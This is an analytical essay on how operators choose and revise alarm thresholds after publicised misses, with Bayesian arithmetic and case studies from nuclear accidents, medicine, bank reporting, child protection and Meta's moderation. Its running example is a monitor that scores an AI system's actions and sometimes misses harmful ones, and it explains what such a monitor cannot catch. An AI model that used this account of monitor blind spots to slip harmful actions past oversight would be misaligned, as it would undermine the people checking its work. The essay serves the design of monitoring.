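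An incident should raise the estimated base rate of real cases only to the extent that it was unexpected. At a threshold of 2.27, the operator in the example expects about 23 misses in every million actions, so learning that one of them happened is no evidence that there were more than 23. The public may have assumed that the monitor caught everything, but the operator had already accepted such misses when choosing the threshold. For NORAD, the four earlier balloons were better evidence about frequency than the famous one.

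An incident sometimes reveals that a missed harmful action can do more damage than the operator had allowed for. Suppose the operator assumed that such an action would at worst delete a few files, and the incident shows that one can also destroy a company's backups. The operator then has reason to raise its estimate of the harm from a miss. But if the original estimate already allowed for disasters of this size, seeing one happen is no reason to raise it.

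The choice of threshold also depends on whose harm the operator counts. A publicised miss brings hearings, lost customers and perhaps a dismissal, which hurt the operator even if the harm to everyone else is no greater than before. An operator who includes these consequences will choose a lower threshold than one who counts only the harm to the people the monitor protects. The lower threshold helps protect the operator from embarrassment, but the monitor wrongly flags more people as a result. I would not call that choice irrational, but it serves a different goal, and an operator who adopts that goal should say so.

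The formula defines the cost of a miss as how much worse it is to miss a case than to catch it. That cost can be small even when the outcome is terrible, if the alarm would have come too late to prevent the harm.

The operator can usually check whether the threshold caused a miss by looking up the missed case's score. In the example, about 71% of the harmful actions missed at a threshold of 2.27 score above 1.5, so lowering the threshold to 1.5 would catch them. The rest would need a still lower threshold. Catching a harmful action that scored 0, the average for harmless actions, would mean flagging half of the million actions.

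Sometimes the monitor did raise an alarm and a person dismissed it. Lowering the threshold doesn't address that failure. The nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, when a tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors, involved a human failure of this kind, though the warning came from research and not from software. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) reports that knowledge of past waves above 10 metres in the area emerged in the 1980s, after the plant was built. The operator ignored it, "deliberately or not". The Japanese safety agency, which the paper describes as captured by the industry it regulated, ignored it too, and more warnings would have gone to the same two organisations.

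Oddly, the formula gives an operator who discovers that reviewers are dismissing correct alarms a reason to issue fewer alarms until the review improves. Suppose an investigation finds that reviewers dismiss half of all correct alarms. A correct alarm then prevents harm only half the time, so its benefit is half what the operator thought, while a false alarm wastes as much time as before. β therefore doubles, and at d′ = 3 the best threshold rises by 0.23.

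*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes a tension that may explain why investigations don't always get this far. An organisation has to interpret a rare event correctly, but its members also have to agree on the interpretation. They can easily agree that the threshold was too high, because that puts the fault in a number that takes minutes to change.

### How much one event changes a rate

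Arithmetic is best suited to testing the premise about the base rate. Statisticians commonly model rare events as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a steady average rate. When the rate is unknown, a gamma distribution can describe the operator's beliefs about it. Its two parameters, a and b, work like a record of a events in b years, so the best estimate of the rate is a/b.

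To update the belief, the operator adds the number of new events to a and the number of additional years observed to b. A large b means a confident belief, which new evidence moves slowly.

Suppose an operator's prior knowledge is equivalent to seeing 2 serious incidents in 10 years, a rate of 0.20 a year, and another happens in year 11. The estimate is now 3 incidents in 11 years, or 0.27 a year. If the base rate of harmful cases has risen in the same proportion, the best threshold falls by about 0.10. A second operator has never seen such an incident and starts with an estimate equivalent to 0.1 incidents in 10 years, or 0.01 a year. The same incident raises that estimate to 1.1 in 11 years, or 0.10 a year, and on the same assumption the best threshold falls by 0.77.

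| Belief before the incident | Rate before | Rate after | Rise | Fall in best threshold (d′ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 events in 10 years | 0.20 | 0.27 | 1.4-fold | 0.10 |
| 1 event in 100 years | 0.010 | 0.020 | 2-fold | 0.23 |
| 0.5 event in 10 years | 0.05 | 0.14 | 2.7-fold | 0.33 |
| 0.1 event in 10 years | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10-fold | 0.77 |

The effect of one incident depends mostly on the number of events in the prior record. If that record has a events in b years, an event in the next year multiplies the estimated rate by (1 + 1/a) × b/(b + 1), where b/(b + 1) is close to 1 unless the record is very short. Two of the operators in the table start from the same rate of one event a century. The one whose estimate rests on the equivalent of a hundred years' experience should double it, while the one who was more or less guessing should multiply it by ten.

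The row with half an event is based on a common default for people with no prior information, the Jeffreys prior, which Kelly and Smith (2009) list in *Bayesian Inference in Risk Assessment*, a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The prior starts from half an event in zero years, and after ten years without an incident it becomes half an event in ten years. An operator with a clean ten-year record and no other knowledge would therefore lower the threshold by about a third of a unit after a first incident, less than half the move from 2.27 to 1.5.

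Their course also contains an ordinary example, in which nuclear plants sometimes lose their outside electricity supply and have to rely on diesel generators. The prior comes from real industry data and is equivalent to 1.58 such losses in 43.96 reactor-years, or 0.036 a year. One system then has one loss in 9.2 years. That record alone gives a rate of 0.109 a year, three times the industry's, but combining it with the prior gives only 0.049. A monitor with d′ = 3 would need to move its threshold by 0.10 to reflect the increase from 0.036 to 0.049.

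A first event of its kind can justify much more. Zeckhauser, Kousky and Pratt (2009), in *Virgin Versus Experienced Risks*, use "virgin risk" for something that has neither happened before nor crossed anyone's mind. They point out that the earlier probability of such an event can't have been zero, since it happened, so someone who had never thought about it must work out what estimate would have been reasonable. In one of their hypothetical cases, the correct response is to raise the probability a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%. (They suspect that most people would go further still.)

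One incident can justify a substantial update even when the risk is familiar. Kousky found that after the great flood of 1993, house prices around St. Louis, Missouri, fell by about 3% in areas where a flood was expected every 500 years, but hardly changed where one was expected every 100 years. Zeckhauser and colleagues argue that owners in the 100-year areas should have reacted too, because the local record goes back only to the early 1800s, the rivers had changed, and the flood was worse than any before it. The gamma rule supports the point about the record, since two centuries contain about two 100-year floods and one more raises the estimated rate by half.

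The same arithmetic means that operators should raise the threshold again when no incidents occur. The operator whose estimated rate rose from 0.20 to 0.27 would return to 0.20 after four quiet years. The one whose estimate rose from 0.01 to 0.10 would need 99 quiet years to return to 0.01. These figures assume that the underlying rate is steady and that someone would have noticed any incident in the quiet years.

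Small adjustments are barely worth making. If the rate rises from 0.20 to 0.27 and the operator leaves the threshold at 2.27, the expected loss from misses and false alarms is only about 1.4% higher than at the new best setting. Large errors in either direction add much more. Moving to 1.5 when the base rate hasn't changed roughly doubles the expected loss, and staying at 2.27 after a tenfold rise makes it about 80% higher than it would be at the best setting. But the second error is larger in absolute terms, because there are many more harmful actions to miss. An operator choosing between those two settings would do better with 1.5 if the chance of a tenfold rise were above about 26%.

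### Four estimates after Fukushima

The weak point here is the prior belief, which depends on the choice of model. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used four statistical models and a list of ten meltdowns since the 1950s to estimate how much Fukushima should raise the expected rate of core meltdowns. The last column below shows how far their results would move a threshold at d′ = 3.

| Model | Meltdowns per reactor-year, before | After | Rise | Fall in best threshold |
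|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, data only | 0.00062 | 0.00067 | 8% | 0.03 |
| Constant rate, gamma prior | 0.00041 | 0.00044 | 8% | 0.03 |
| Rate with a steady downward trend | 0.0000097 | 0.000032 | 3.3-fold | 0.40 |
| Recent years count for more | 0.000044 | 0.0020 | 44-fold | 1.26 |

All four models use the same accident. The constant-rate models treat a reactor from 1960 as equivalent to one from 2010, so adding one meltdown to the nine others over some 14,000 reactor-years barely changes their estimates. The model in the bottom row discounts old evidence. By 2010 it gave the early accidents almost no weight and its estimate had become very low, so a new accident could change that estimate a great deal.

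Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer the discounting model because a statistical test rejected the assumption that accidents in different years are independent. Their abstract describes the rise as tenfold, but their results give a 44-fold rise, which they defend as not unrealistic. In a later version, *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?* (2014), they again found a greater increase with this model than with the classic ones. They are surely right that a 1960s reactor is a poor guide to a modern one. But a model in which one accident can cancel decades of improvement depends heavily on how quickly it discounts older data, and ten accidents are not many for estimating that rate.

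Fukushima can be counted as one accident or as three, since three reactors melted down. Two French writers, Benjamin Dessus and Bernard Laponche, counted it as three, added Chernobyl, and divided the total by 14,000 reactor-years. Multiplying that rate by Europe's 143 reactors and 30 years gave an expected 1.22 accidents, which under a Poisson model corresponds to about a 70% chance of at least one. Dessus and Laponche presented the result as the certainty of an accident.

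Disagreement about how likely an accident was before the incident can affect the threshold more than the incident itself. Bizet and Lévêque (2016) compare two estimates for a fleet of 400 reactors: one major accident every 25 years, based on past accidents, and one every 2,500 years, based on engineering studies of how reactors fail. At d′ = 3, that hundredfold gap shifts the threshold by 1.54, more than any of the four models would shift it after Fukushima. Two operators with the same monitor and the same incident could reasonably choose very different thresholds if their initial estimates differed that much.

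### Misses that become news

The arithmetic so far assumes that the operator learns of every serious incident. In practice, operators often learn of a miss only because it was publicised. The expected number of publicised misses is the number of cases, times the base rate, times the share of real cases that the monitor misses, times the chance that a miss becomes public. An increase in any of these factors would raise the expected number, but only a higher base rate would support the premise that real cases have become more common.

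Incidents can become more frequent just because there are more cases, which is easy to overlook. If the AI system in the example takes ten million actions instead of one million, the monitor will miss about 230 harmful ones instead of 23, and ten times as many may reach the news. The base rate is the same, so the best threshold is still 2.27. Zeckhauser and colleagues note that outsiders often can't tell how many "trials" there were, such as how many terrorist plots the authorities have prevented. An operator can usually count them, and should before comparing this year's incidents with last year's.

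One striking failure also makes later misses more likely to be publicised, because journalists look for them and employees become more willing to report them. Three stories in a month may then reflect the same number of misses as one story did before. Treating them as three independent pieces of evidence, by adding 3 to the gamma record, would exaggerate the change in the miss rate.

Selection by size creates another bias. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Inferences from alarming events*, studied what can be inferred from the first event that anyone notices, when people notice only large enough events. Suppose the first noticed disaster happens after ten years, and only a third of noticeable events are at least that large. Noticeable events then happen about once in ten years, and events at least as large as the first happen about once in thirty. Someone who forgets that a smaller event would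 also have attracted attention would estimate once in ten years for the larger events too. Pratt and Zeckhauser found that this mistake can easily overstate risks by a factor of 3. At d′ = 3, an operator who made it would set the threshold 0.37 too low.

Selective publicity can also hide a problem. When the harm is hard to trace, almost no misses become public, so one publicised case may represent hundreds of misses. How strongly the operator should react depends on the chance that a miss becomes public, which is rarely known.

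### Cases the score does not measure

An incident may involve a kind of harmful case that the score cannot distinguish from harmless ones. The monitor in the example might look for destructive commands, while the harmful action in the news was a polite email that tricked someone into revealing a password. For that kind of case d′ is zero, and it is nearly zero when a speed gate has to tell balloons from birds.

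Lowering the threshold would catch a few such emails by luck. If 100 of them are among the million actions and score just like harmless ones, lowering the threshold from 2.27 to 1.5 flags 5 or 6 more of them and about 55,100 more harmless actions. This is no better than picking actions at random, with about 10,000 false alarms for each extra email caught.

This is also where a single incident can be most informative. Suppose the missed action scored 0 or less. Under the normal model with d′ = 3, only about one miss in 170 would score that low. If the score can't detect this kind of action at all, about half of the misses would. A score that low is therefore nearly 90 times as likely in the second case. Real scores fit the normal curve less well in the tails, and the true ratio could be much smaller, but the score would still be stronger evidence than one event usually adds to a well-known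 rate. An operator who only counts incidents, without looking at their scores, misses this evidence.

Bayes' rule is less help in deciding what to believe after an event that nobody had foreseen, because it redistributes probability among possibilities that someone has already listed. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2022) tested the proposal that people make room for the new possibility but keep the relative likelihoods of the old ones the same. In two experiments, participants did not systematically depart from that pattern.

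Under the proposal, discovering harmful emails doesn't change the monitor's odds of a destructive command versus a harmless action. If each kind of error is also as bad as before, the best threshold for detecting destructive commands is still 2.27, and detecting harmful emails requires a different score.

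## How publicised failures change operators' judgement

The best threshold depends on the base rate, the consequences of each kind of error and d′. An operator who has just read about a failure may not recalculate any of these, and may instead remember the case that went wrong or wonder who will be blamed for the next one. Psychologists and economists have proposed several ways a failure could change a threshold, but their theories differ on how long the change lasts and sometimes on whether the threshold falls at all. Most of the field evidence concerns doctors, banks and social workers, and none of it measures a threshold set in software.

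### Ease of recall

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1973 that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a rule of thumb they called availability. In one experiment, people heard a list of 39 names, of which 19 belonged to famous people of one sex and 20 to less famous people of the other. When asked which sex had more names, 80 of 99 participants wrongly chose the one with the famous names. Publicity may similarly make a failure easier for operators to recall, and so lead them to overestimate how common such failures are.

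After a publicised miss, an operator who relies on recall will overestimate how often failures occur and set the threshold too low, even if they judge the costs of misses and false alarms accurately. But memorable experience can also make people overlook things. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* gives the example of an emergency doctor who may mistake a torn aorta for a heart attack because they see heart attacks often. If the same doctor had once had a dramatic case of a misdiagnosed torn aorta, they would be more likely to mistake a heart attack for a torn aorta.

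Ly (2021), in *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, looked for the effect in the records of patients who arrived short of breath at 104 American veterans' hospitals between 2011 and 2018. A few such patients have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can kill, and the doctor has to decide whom to test for one. The data covered 7,370 doctors and 416,720 visits (Physician's Weekly, 2021). For each doctor who had a patient with a clot, Ly compared the doctor's testing of other patients in the 60 days before and after that diagnosis.

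The average testing rate was 9%. It rose by about 1.4 percentage points, or 15%, in the first ten days after the diagnosis, and Ly found no statistically significant change over the next 50 days. If nearly all of these patients had no clot, the rise is the same as would come from lowering a threshold by about 0.08 standard deviations.

A vivid memory that soon weakens explains the fading better than learning about the base rate does. One patient's clot is little evidence of the next patient's risk, and a doctor who had learned that clots were more common would still have known it on the eleventh day. But Ly studied the effect of diagnosing a clot, which is usually a success, so the study is better evidence about recall than about failure.

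Evidence about missed clots is more limited. In *I Can't Find Anything Wrong*, an interview study of 28 family doctors, an earlier failure to diagnose a clot was one of four considerations that led them to suspect a clot. The interviews don't show how much more often those doctors sent patients for tests.

### Judging a decision by its outcome

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated a different error in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). Students read about a doctor's decision to operate, including the odds of success, and learned whether the patient lived or died. They rated the same decision as worse when the patient died, even though the doctor had the same information in both cases.

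People can judge a threshold in the same way. Anyone who judges the running example's threshold of 2.27 by one of its 23 expected misses will think the setting was a mistake, even if they estimate the base rate accurately. Unlike recall, which distorts forecasts of what will happen next, outcome bias distorts how people judge a choice already made.

When an investigator doesn't know how someone made a decision, a bad result is some evidence that the decision was careless. Baron and Hershey removed this reason for considering the outcome by telling participants everything the doctor knew. An operator can do nearly the same by recording how many misses they expect when they choose the threshold.

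In principle, outcome bias could also raise thresholds, because people could judge a threshold by its worst false alarm. If one of the objects shot down in February 2023 had turned out to be a Chinese surveillance balloon, the order to fire would have looked far-sighted, even though officials would have known no more when they gave it. The bias pushes towards lower thresholds only when the outcomes people hear about result from misses.

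### Thresholds that move after each error

The mathematician Mark Kac proposed in the 1960s that an observer could adjust a threshold without knowing the base rate or the costs. In Kac's model the observer lowers the threshold by a fixed step after every miss, raises it by a fixed step after every false alarm, and leaves it alone after a correct answer. The threshold then hovers around the point where the two pressures balance:

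p × miss rate × step down = (1 − p) × false alarm rate × step up

Here p is the base rate. If the steps are equal, the threshold settles where misses and false alarms are equally frequent. In the running example, that is at about 3.78, where the monitor misses 78 of the 100 harmful actions and raises 78 false alarms. The threshold would settle at 2.27 only if the step after a miss were about 500 times as large as the step after a false alarm, and at 1.5 only if it were 10,000 times as large. With steps that unequal, one miss causes an obvious drop in the threshold that takes hundreds or thousands of false alarms to undo.

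The model assumes that the observer learns of every error, but operators usually don't. If they hear about false alarms but not misses, the threshold rises gradually until a miss becomes public, then falls suddenly. If nobody counts the false alarms, the threshold can only fall.

Michel Treisman and Thomas Williams offered a more detailed model in *A Theory of Criterion Setting with an Application to Sequential Dependencies* (1984). In it, the observer's threshold moves slightly after every trial, even without an error, and each shift fades with time. One process, tracking, makes the observer more likely to repeat the last answer, because an object that was there a moment ago is probably still there. Another, stabilisation, pulls the threshold towards the average of recent evidence.

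Tracking would produce a temporary rise in "yes" answers after a detection, which resembles what Ly found. However, Treisman and Williams were explaining laboratory trials run in quick succession, and the doctors Ly studied took days to return to normal, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

### A miss that changed nothing

Warfarin helps prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, but it can cause serious bleeding. Doctors therefore need a threshold for prescribing it. In *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation*, Choudhry and colleagues (2006) used health records from Ontario, Canada, to see what doctors did after a patient bled on warfarin or had a stroke without it.

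In one study, 530 doctors each had a patient bleed while taking warfarin and treated other patients with atrial fibrillation in the 90 days before and after the bleed. The odds that a doctor prescribed warfarin to those other patients were 21% lower after the bleed, though the 95% confidence interval runs from a 38% reduction to no change. The same doctors didn't change their prescribing of ACE inhibitors, heart drugs unrelated to bleeding, so they hadn't simply become more reluctant to prescribe drugs in general.

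Other doctors had a patient who suffered a stroke while not taking warfarin. This is the closest event in the study to a miss, since the drug might have prevented the stroke. If misses generally lowered thresholds, these doctors should have started prescribing more warfarin, but Choudhry and colleagues found no significant change. Doctors had plenty of room to prescribe more. *Impact of stated barriers on proposed warfarin prescription for atrial fibrillation* reports that studies suggest only 30–60% of suitable patients take the drug.

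Ease of recall can't easily explain the difference, because a stroke is at least as memorable as a bleed. Responsibility may explain it better. Bleeding is a known effect of a drug the doctor chose, while a stroke can look like the natural course of the disease, so the doctor may not see it as an error to correct. People also tend to feel worse about harm they cause than about harm they fail to prevent. The prescribing data can't separate these explanations.

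The bleeding effect also lasted longer than Ly's. The reduction in prescribing was greater among patients whom the doctor treated longer after the bleed.

Neither medical study involved publicity, which could matter a great deal. A newspaper story about a miss makes the error public and often names the people responsible, whereas no one was obliged to tell the Ontario doctors that the stroke was their fault. The warfarin result shows that misses don't always lower thresholds, but a public accusation might still have changed how these doctors prescribed.

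### Punishing only misses

Banks in many countries must report transactions that they suspect of hiding the proceeds of crime. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled what happens when the government fines a bank for failing to report money laundering but never for reporting an innocent customer. A bank that wants to minimise its own costs files a report whenever

chance of laundering × chance the government discovers it × fine > cost of filing

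The bank's cut-off probability is the cost of filing divided by the product of the chance of discovery and the fine. The formula leaves out the harm to an innocent customer and the investigator's wasted time. A tenfold increase in the fine lowers the cut-off to a tenth of its previous value, whether or not laundering has become more common.

In an example with invented figures, 1% of transfers are money laundering. A warning sign appears in 90% of laundering transfers and 10% of legal ones, so the chance of laundering is 8.3% with the sign and 0.11% without it. Filing a report costs the bank $100, and the government discovers 1% of unreported laundering.

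| Fine | Bank's cut-off probability | Transfers the bank reports | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10% | None | – |
| $1 million | 1% | Those with the warning sign | 8.3% |
| $10 million | 0.1% | All | 1% |

At $10 million, an investigator who opens a report at random does no better than one who picks a transfer at random. The bank knows which transfers are suspicious, but investigators can no longer tell from its reports.

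In Takáts's full model, the government also decides how hard to investigate, and the bank must pay to look for warning signs. With low fines, the bank doesn't look. With moderate fines, it looks and reports only what seems suspicious, and the number of successful prosecutions rises. With very high fines, it reports everything, and prosecutions fall back to the level they would have had with no fines at all. Society is then worse off than without fines, because it pays for monitoring and reporting that provide no useful information.

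The model even implies that the fine should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. The government will investigate harder anyway, which makes not reporting a case riskier for the bank, and also raising the fine may lead the bank to report everything.

This conclusion depends on each report being a simple yes or no. If banks could also say how suspicious a transfer looked, and did so honestly, investigators could start with the most suspicious cases and the extra reports would do less damage. Italian banks do grade each report's risk from 1 to 5.

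### Evidence from American and Italian banks

Takáts found American figures that fit the model. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Banks' reports increased by about 20,400 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 44,500 a year from 2001 to 2004, after the September 11 attacks made terrorist financing a national concern. Federal money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered were roughly stable. In 2005 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US agency that collects the reports, complained that banks increasingly believed the way to avoid trouble was to file more reports, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

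These trends are suggestive, but prosecutors can bring fewer cases for many reasons, and Takáts calls the evidence scattered. Reports can also rise without a lower threshold. *Dirty Money* (Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, 2022) argues that banks under pressure to make profits report laxly, which attracts criminal customers and leads to more suspicious activity. The study found more reports in US counties where banks faced more competition and earned less.

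More recent American figures show that the reports still contain useful information. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), banks and other firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year, up from 4.3 million in 2022. Only 11.7% of the tax authority's new criminal investigations began with a filing under the bank secrecy law, but 88.6% had a main subject who appeared in at least one such filing. About nine in ten surveyed users called the data valuable, though FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit what the survey can show. These figures don't show whether the additional half million reports added useful information.

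The best evidence against the crying wolf effect is *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), which followed 736 Italian banks through 2012 and 2013. Inspectors visited 325 of them. The inspected banks filed an average of 22 suspicious transaction reports a quarter before the visit and 40 afterwards. After matching them with similar uninspected banks, Gara and colleagues attributed an increase of only about 18% to the inspections, mainly at banks that the authorities disciplined.

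Those banks' low-risk and high-risk reports, as rated by Italy's financial intelligence agency, rose by similar amounts, about 1.6 and 1.7 a quarter per bank, and the share of high-risk reports didn't change significantly. If the banks had merely lowered their thresholds, the additional reports should have been weaker than the old ones. The published version, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks’ reporting of suspicious transactions* (2024), offers suggestive evidence that the banks put in more effort and became better at screening. In signal detection terms, they may have raised d′ as well as lowering the threshold.

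This doesn't refute Takáts, whose model also predicts that penalties add information up to a point, which Italian banks may not have reached. The ratings aren't fully independent, since the agency that made them also carried out some of the inspections. In *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (2022), dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion from Italian data for 2009 to 2012, after Italy had asked banks to rely more on their own judgement of risk. They think false alarms probably increased and misses decreased, but they inferred the fall in misses from a model rather than observing it. Gara and colleagues' comparison of inspected and uninspected banks is stronger evidence about the effects of pressure from a regulator.

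American regulators are moving towards the weaker penalties that Takáts recommended. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly (2026 Q3)* (2026) describes proposed rules under which federal banking agencies would concentrate enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures rather than isolated ones. If the agencies adopt the rules, Takáts's model predicts fewer reports but a higher share worth investigating.

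Operators are sometimes held accountable for false alarms as well as for missed cases. Takáts mentions that a bank falsely reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, for money laundering, and the error became news because of who he was. Most wrongly reported customers have no such access to the press, and many never find out that they were reported.

### Care applications after the Baby P case

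Peter Connelly, whom the press called Baby P, was 17 months old when he died in Tottenham, north London, in 2007, after months of abuse at home. The local council, Haringey, had been responsible for protecting him. After the case became national news on 11 November 2008, English councils began asking family courts for many more care orders, which allow a council to take a child into care.

The increase began quickly. The Children and Family Court Advisory and Support Service (Cafcass), which represents children in these cases, received 590 applications in November 2008 and 714 in December, according to CYP Now's *“Baby P effect” leads to independent guardian delays*. The Independent's *Children in care numbers soar* reported 784 applications in June 2009, more than double the 368 of a year earlier. The doubling overstates the change, because June 2008 was unusually quiet. The monthly average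 for the year to March 2009 was about 540.

Annual totals from The Independent's *Care applications for children continue to rise* give a better picture:

| Year | Care applications | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2008/09 | 6,488 | – |
| 2009/10 | 8,832 | +36% |
| 2010/11 | 9,204 | +4% |
| 2011/12 | 10,236 | +11% |

Cafcass attributed part of the early rise to social workers who referred "lower level concerns" for fear of under-reacting. This looks like a clear example of a publicised miss lowering a threshold. The threshold was for taking action, since a council normally knows a good deal about a family before going to court.

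However, the publicity can't explain the whole increase. Carson wrote in Community Care in 2009 that the authorities weren't sure how much of it came from the recession, which may have led to more family breakdown and abuse. Cafcass later surveyed children's guardians, the professionals who represent a child in court. In 2012 they still cited the Baby P effect, but they more often mentioned the practices of individual councils (Full Fact, *Is the case of Baby P still driving a rise in applications*). National news reached every council, but changes in applications varied greatly between them. Local Government Lawyer's *Care applications up 70% since Baby P but major variations among councils* reports increases at 139 councils and decreases at 13.

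The increase also lasted far longer than a vivid memory would. Solicitors Journal's *The rising demand of care applications* reports that many people expected applications to fall after the initial spike, but the six highest monthly totals of the previous five years all came in 2015. By then councils faced other pressures, including new case law and possible criticism from Ofsted, the schools and children's services inspectorate. Fear of such criticism can keep a council cautious after the initial publicity has faded.

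### Whether the extra cases were unfounded

If councils had simply become frightened, many of the new applications would probably be premature or unnecessary, and some evidence suggests they were. The share of children with no previous involvement with children's services rose from 11.5% in Cafcass's 2009 study to 19.8% in the 2012 study, according to CYP Now's *Councils intervene earlier to take children into care*. But councils may have gone to court sooner either because they were acting on weaker evidence or because they had stopped waiting too long.

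The guardians mostly favoured the second explanation. In 2012 they thought that applications were better timed than in 2009. Family Law reported that about 300 guardians surveyed in November 2013 thought councils were generally bringing the right cases to court. Their main complaint was delay. They judged 39% of the applications in that survey too late, up by a third in two years (Hayes, 2014, *Children's guardians report rise in late care cases*).

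So the extra applications don't appear to have been mostly false alarms, and councils' earlier threshold may well have been too high. But that judgement comes from guardians, who had read the same news as the social workers. If the Baby P case changed what guardians regarded as dangerous, they would approve of applications they might once have questioned. They also saw only the families that councils took to court, so they couldn't say how many others went through a frightening investigation for nothing. Court decisions would be a better test, because judges should have granted orders in a smaller share of the additional cases if those cases had been weak.

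### A category that widens when cases become rare

A threshold can also fall without any failure. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed students 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 trials, they made blue dots rarer for some students. Those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, while students who saw a constant mix did not.

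The effect persisted when people were warned that blue dots would become rarer and when they were paid to stay consistent. It appeared whether the change was sudden or gradual. The same thing happened with more complex judgements. As threatening faces became rare, participants saw more neutral faces as threats, and as unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected more ambiguous ones. Treisman and Williams's stabilisation process would produce this pattern, since a threshold that follows the average of recent evidence moves towards purple when most dots are purple.

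When the worst cases become rare, reviewers may start to count milder ones, so successful prevention can itself lower thresholds. This is a serious alternative to explanations based on incidents. If a company's fixes after an incident make the worst cases rare and its threshold then falls, an observer might credit the incident with a change that it caused only indirectly, or not at all.

Timing helps to distinguish the two. Levari and colleagues also made blue dots more common in one study, and participants became stricter about what counted as blue. If prevalence is the only influence, a sudden run of real cases should therefore raise thresholds. Nothing suggests that serious child abuse became rarer in the weeks after 11 November 2008, so a widening category is a poor explanation for the jump in applications that December. A widening category could have contributed to the slower growth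 in later years, but the application figures don't show how common serious cases were.

When cases are rare, people can also become stricter about what counts as one. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that a large body of research, mostly on visual search, finds that people miss more targets when targets are rare, because they demand stronger evidence before saying that one is there. Feedback seems to explain much of why people become stricter in some situations and more lenient in others. A possible reason, based on Kac's model, is that people who learn of all their errors hear mainly about false alarms when real cases are rare, and so become stricter. Reviewers who never find out whether they were right don't get this correction.

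### From a person's judgement to a stored setting

The experiments and the two medical studies are about individuals, who have no numerical threshold to look up and change. The bank and care studies are about organisations, but their data are counts of reports and court applications, which depend on staff as well as rules. Many banks use software to select transactions for review, and a bank could file more reports because it lowered the software's cut-off or because its staff dismissed fewer alerts. Gara and colleagues' data don't show which of these happened.

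The doctors in Ly's study went back to their usual testing rate within weeks, without anyone deciding that they should. A software threshold will probably not revert in this way, because it stays where it is until someone changes it. If an operator lowers it in the first ten days after an incident, the new setting will remain after the memory that prompted it has faded, unless someone has the job of reviewing it.

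Unlike the doctors, operators can also use software to run old cases through a proposed threshold before adopting it and count the extra alarms. An operator who does this can still give in to public pressure, but will at least know roughly how many false alarms to expect.

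## Threshold changes at Meta in 2023 and OpenAI in 2026

Meta and OpenAI both use software to search for rule-breaking in far more material than their staff could read. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Meta lowered the scores at which its software removed posts from the region. It was responding to a surge in violent posts rather than a publicised miss. OpenAI's case did begin with a publicised failure. After a school shooting in Canada in February 2026, the company faced questions about its rule for telling the police about a user, a threshold that people apply. Its software had flagged the attacker eight months before the shooting.

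### Meta's cut-offs after 7 October 2023

Meta scores posts on Facebook and Instagram with classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a post is to break a particular rule. When a score passes a set threshold, the software can remove the post without human review. The alarm and the response are then the same event, as they are when Claude Code's automatic check blocks an action.

The attack on 7 October killed an estimated 1,200 people, and Hamas took roughly 240 hostages. Israel began a military campaign in Gaza, and people posted far more violent and graphic material than usual. Meta responded by lowering the confidence levels for automatic removal, according to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital*. The board is an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, and *Al-Shifa Hospital* is one of two decisions about the conflict that it published in December 2023. The change covered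 posts from Israel and Gaza in every language. The board's summary of the two decisions lists the four classifiers affected: graphic violence, hate speech, incitement to violence, and bullying.

The decisions don't give the old or new settings, but The Wall Street Journal reported figures in October 2023 for a related system that hides comments. Meta normally hid a comment when its software rated it at least 80% likely to be hostile. After the attack, Meta cut this threshold to 40% for much of the region, and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories.

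If those percentages are accurate probabilities, an 80% cut-off makes sense for a company that thinks hiding a harmless comment is four times as bad as leaving a hostile one visible. A 25% cut-off makes sense if the company thinks leaving the hostile comment visible is three times as bad as hiding the harmless one. Moving from 80% to 25% therefore implies a twelvefold change in how bad it considers one error relative to the other, slightly more than the tenfold change that would justify moving from 2.27 to 1.5 in the running example.

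| Cut-off for hiding a comment | Harm of hiding a harmless comment, relative to missing a hostile one | Harmless share of comments exactly at the cut-off | Rise in the odds of hostility that would justify the cut-off at the old costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 20% | – |
| 40% | 0.67 | 60% | 6-fold |
| 25% | 0.33 | 75% | 12-fold |

The last column covers the possibility that Meta didn't change its view of how serious each kind of error was. A classifier's percentages reflect the mix of comments it was trained on. If hostile comments suddenly become more common, the software will rate them too low until someone retrains or adjusts it. If the odds that a comment is hostile rise sixfold, a comment that the software still rates at 40% actually has an 80% chance of being hostile, and the lower cut-off only restores the old standard.

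The surge in hostile comments justified lowering the threshold somewhat. How far depends on how much the share of comments that were hostile rose, rather than their number. The Oversight Board calls the surge "exceptional" but gives no figure. People were presumably also posting many more harmless comments about the war, so the share would have risen less than the number.

Limited review capacity was another reason to lower the thresholds. A doubtful post that the software leaves up does little harm if reviewers have time to catch it, but if they are too busy, the same post may stay up for days and do more harm.

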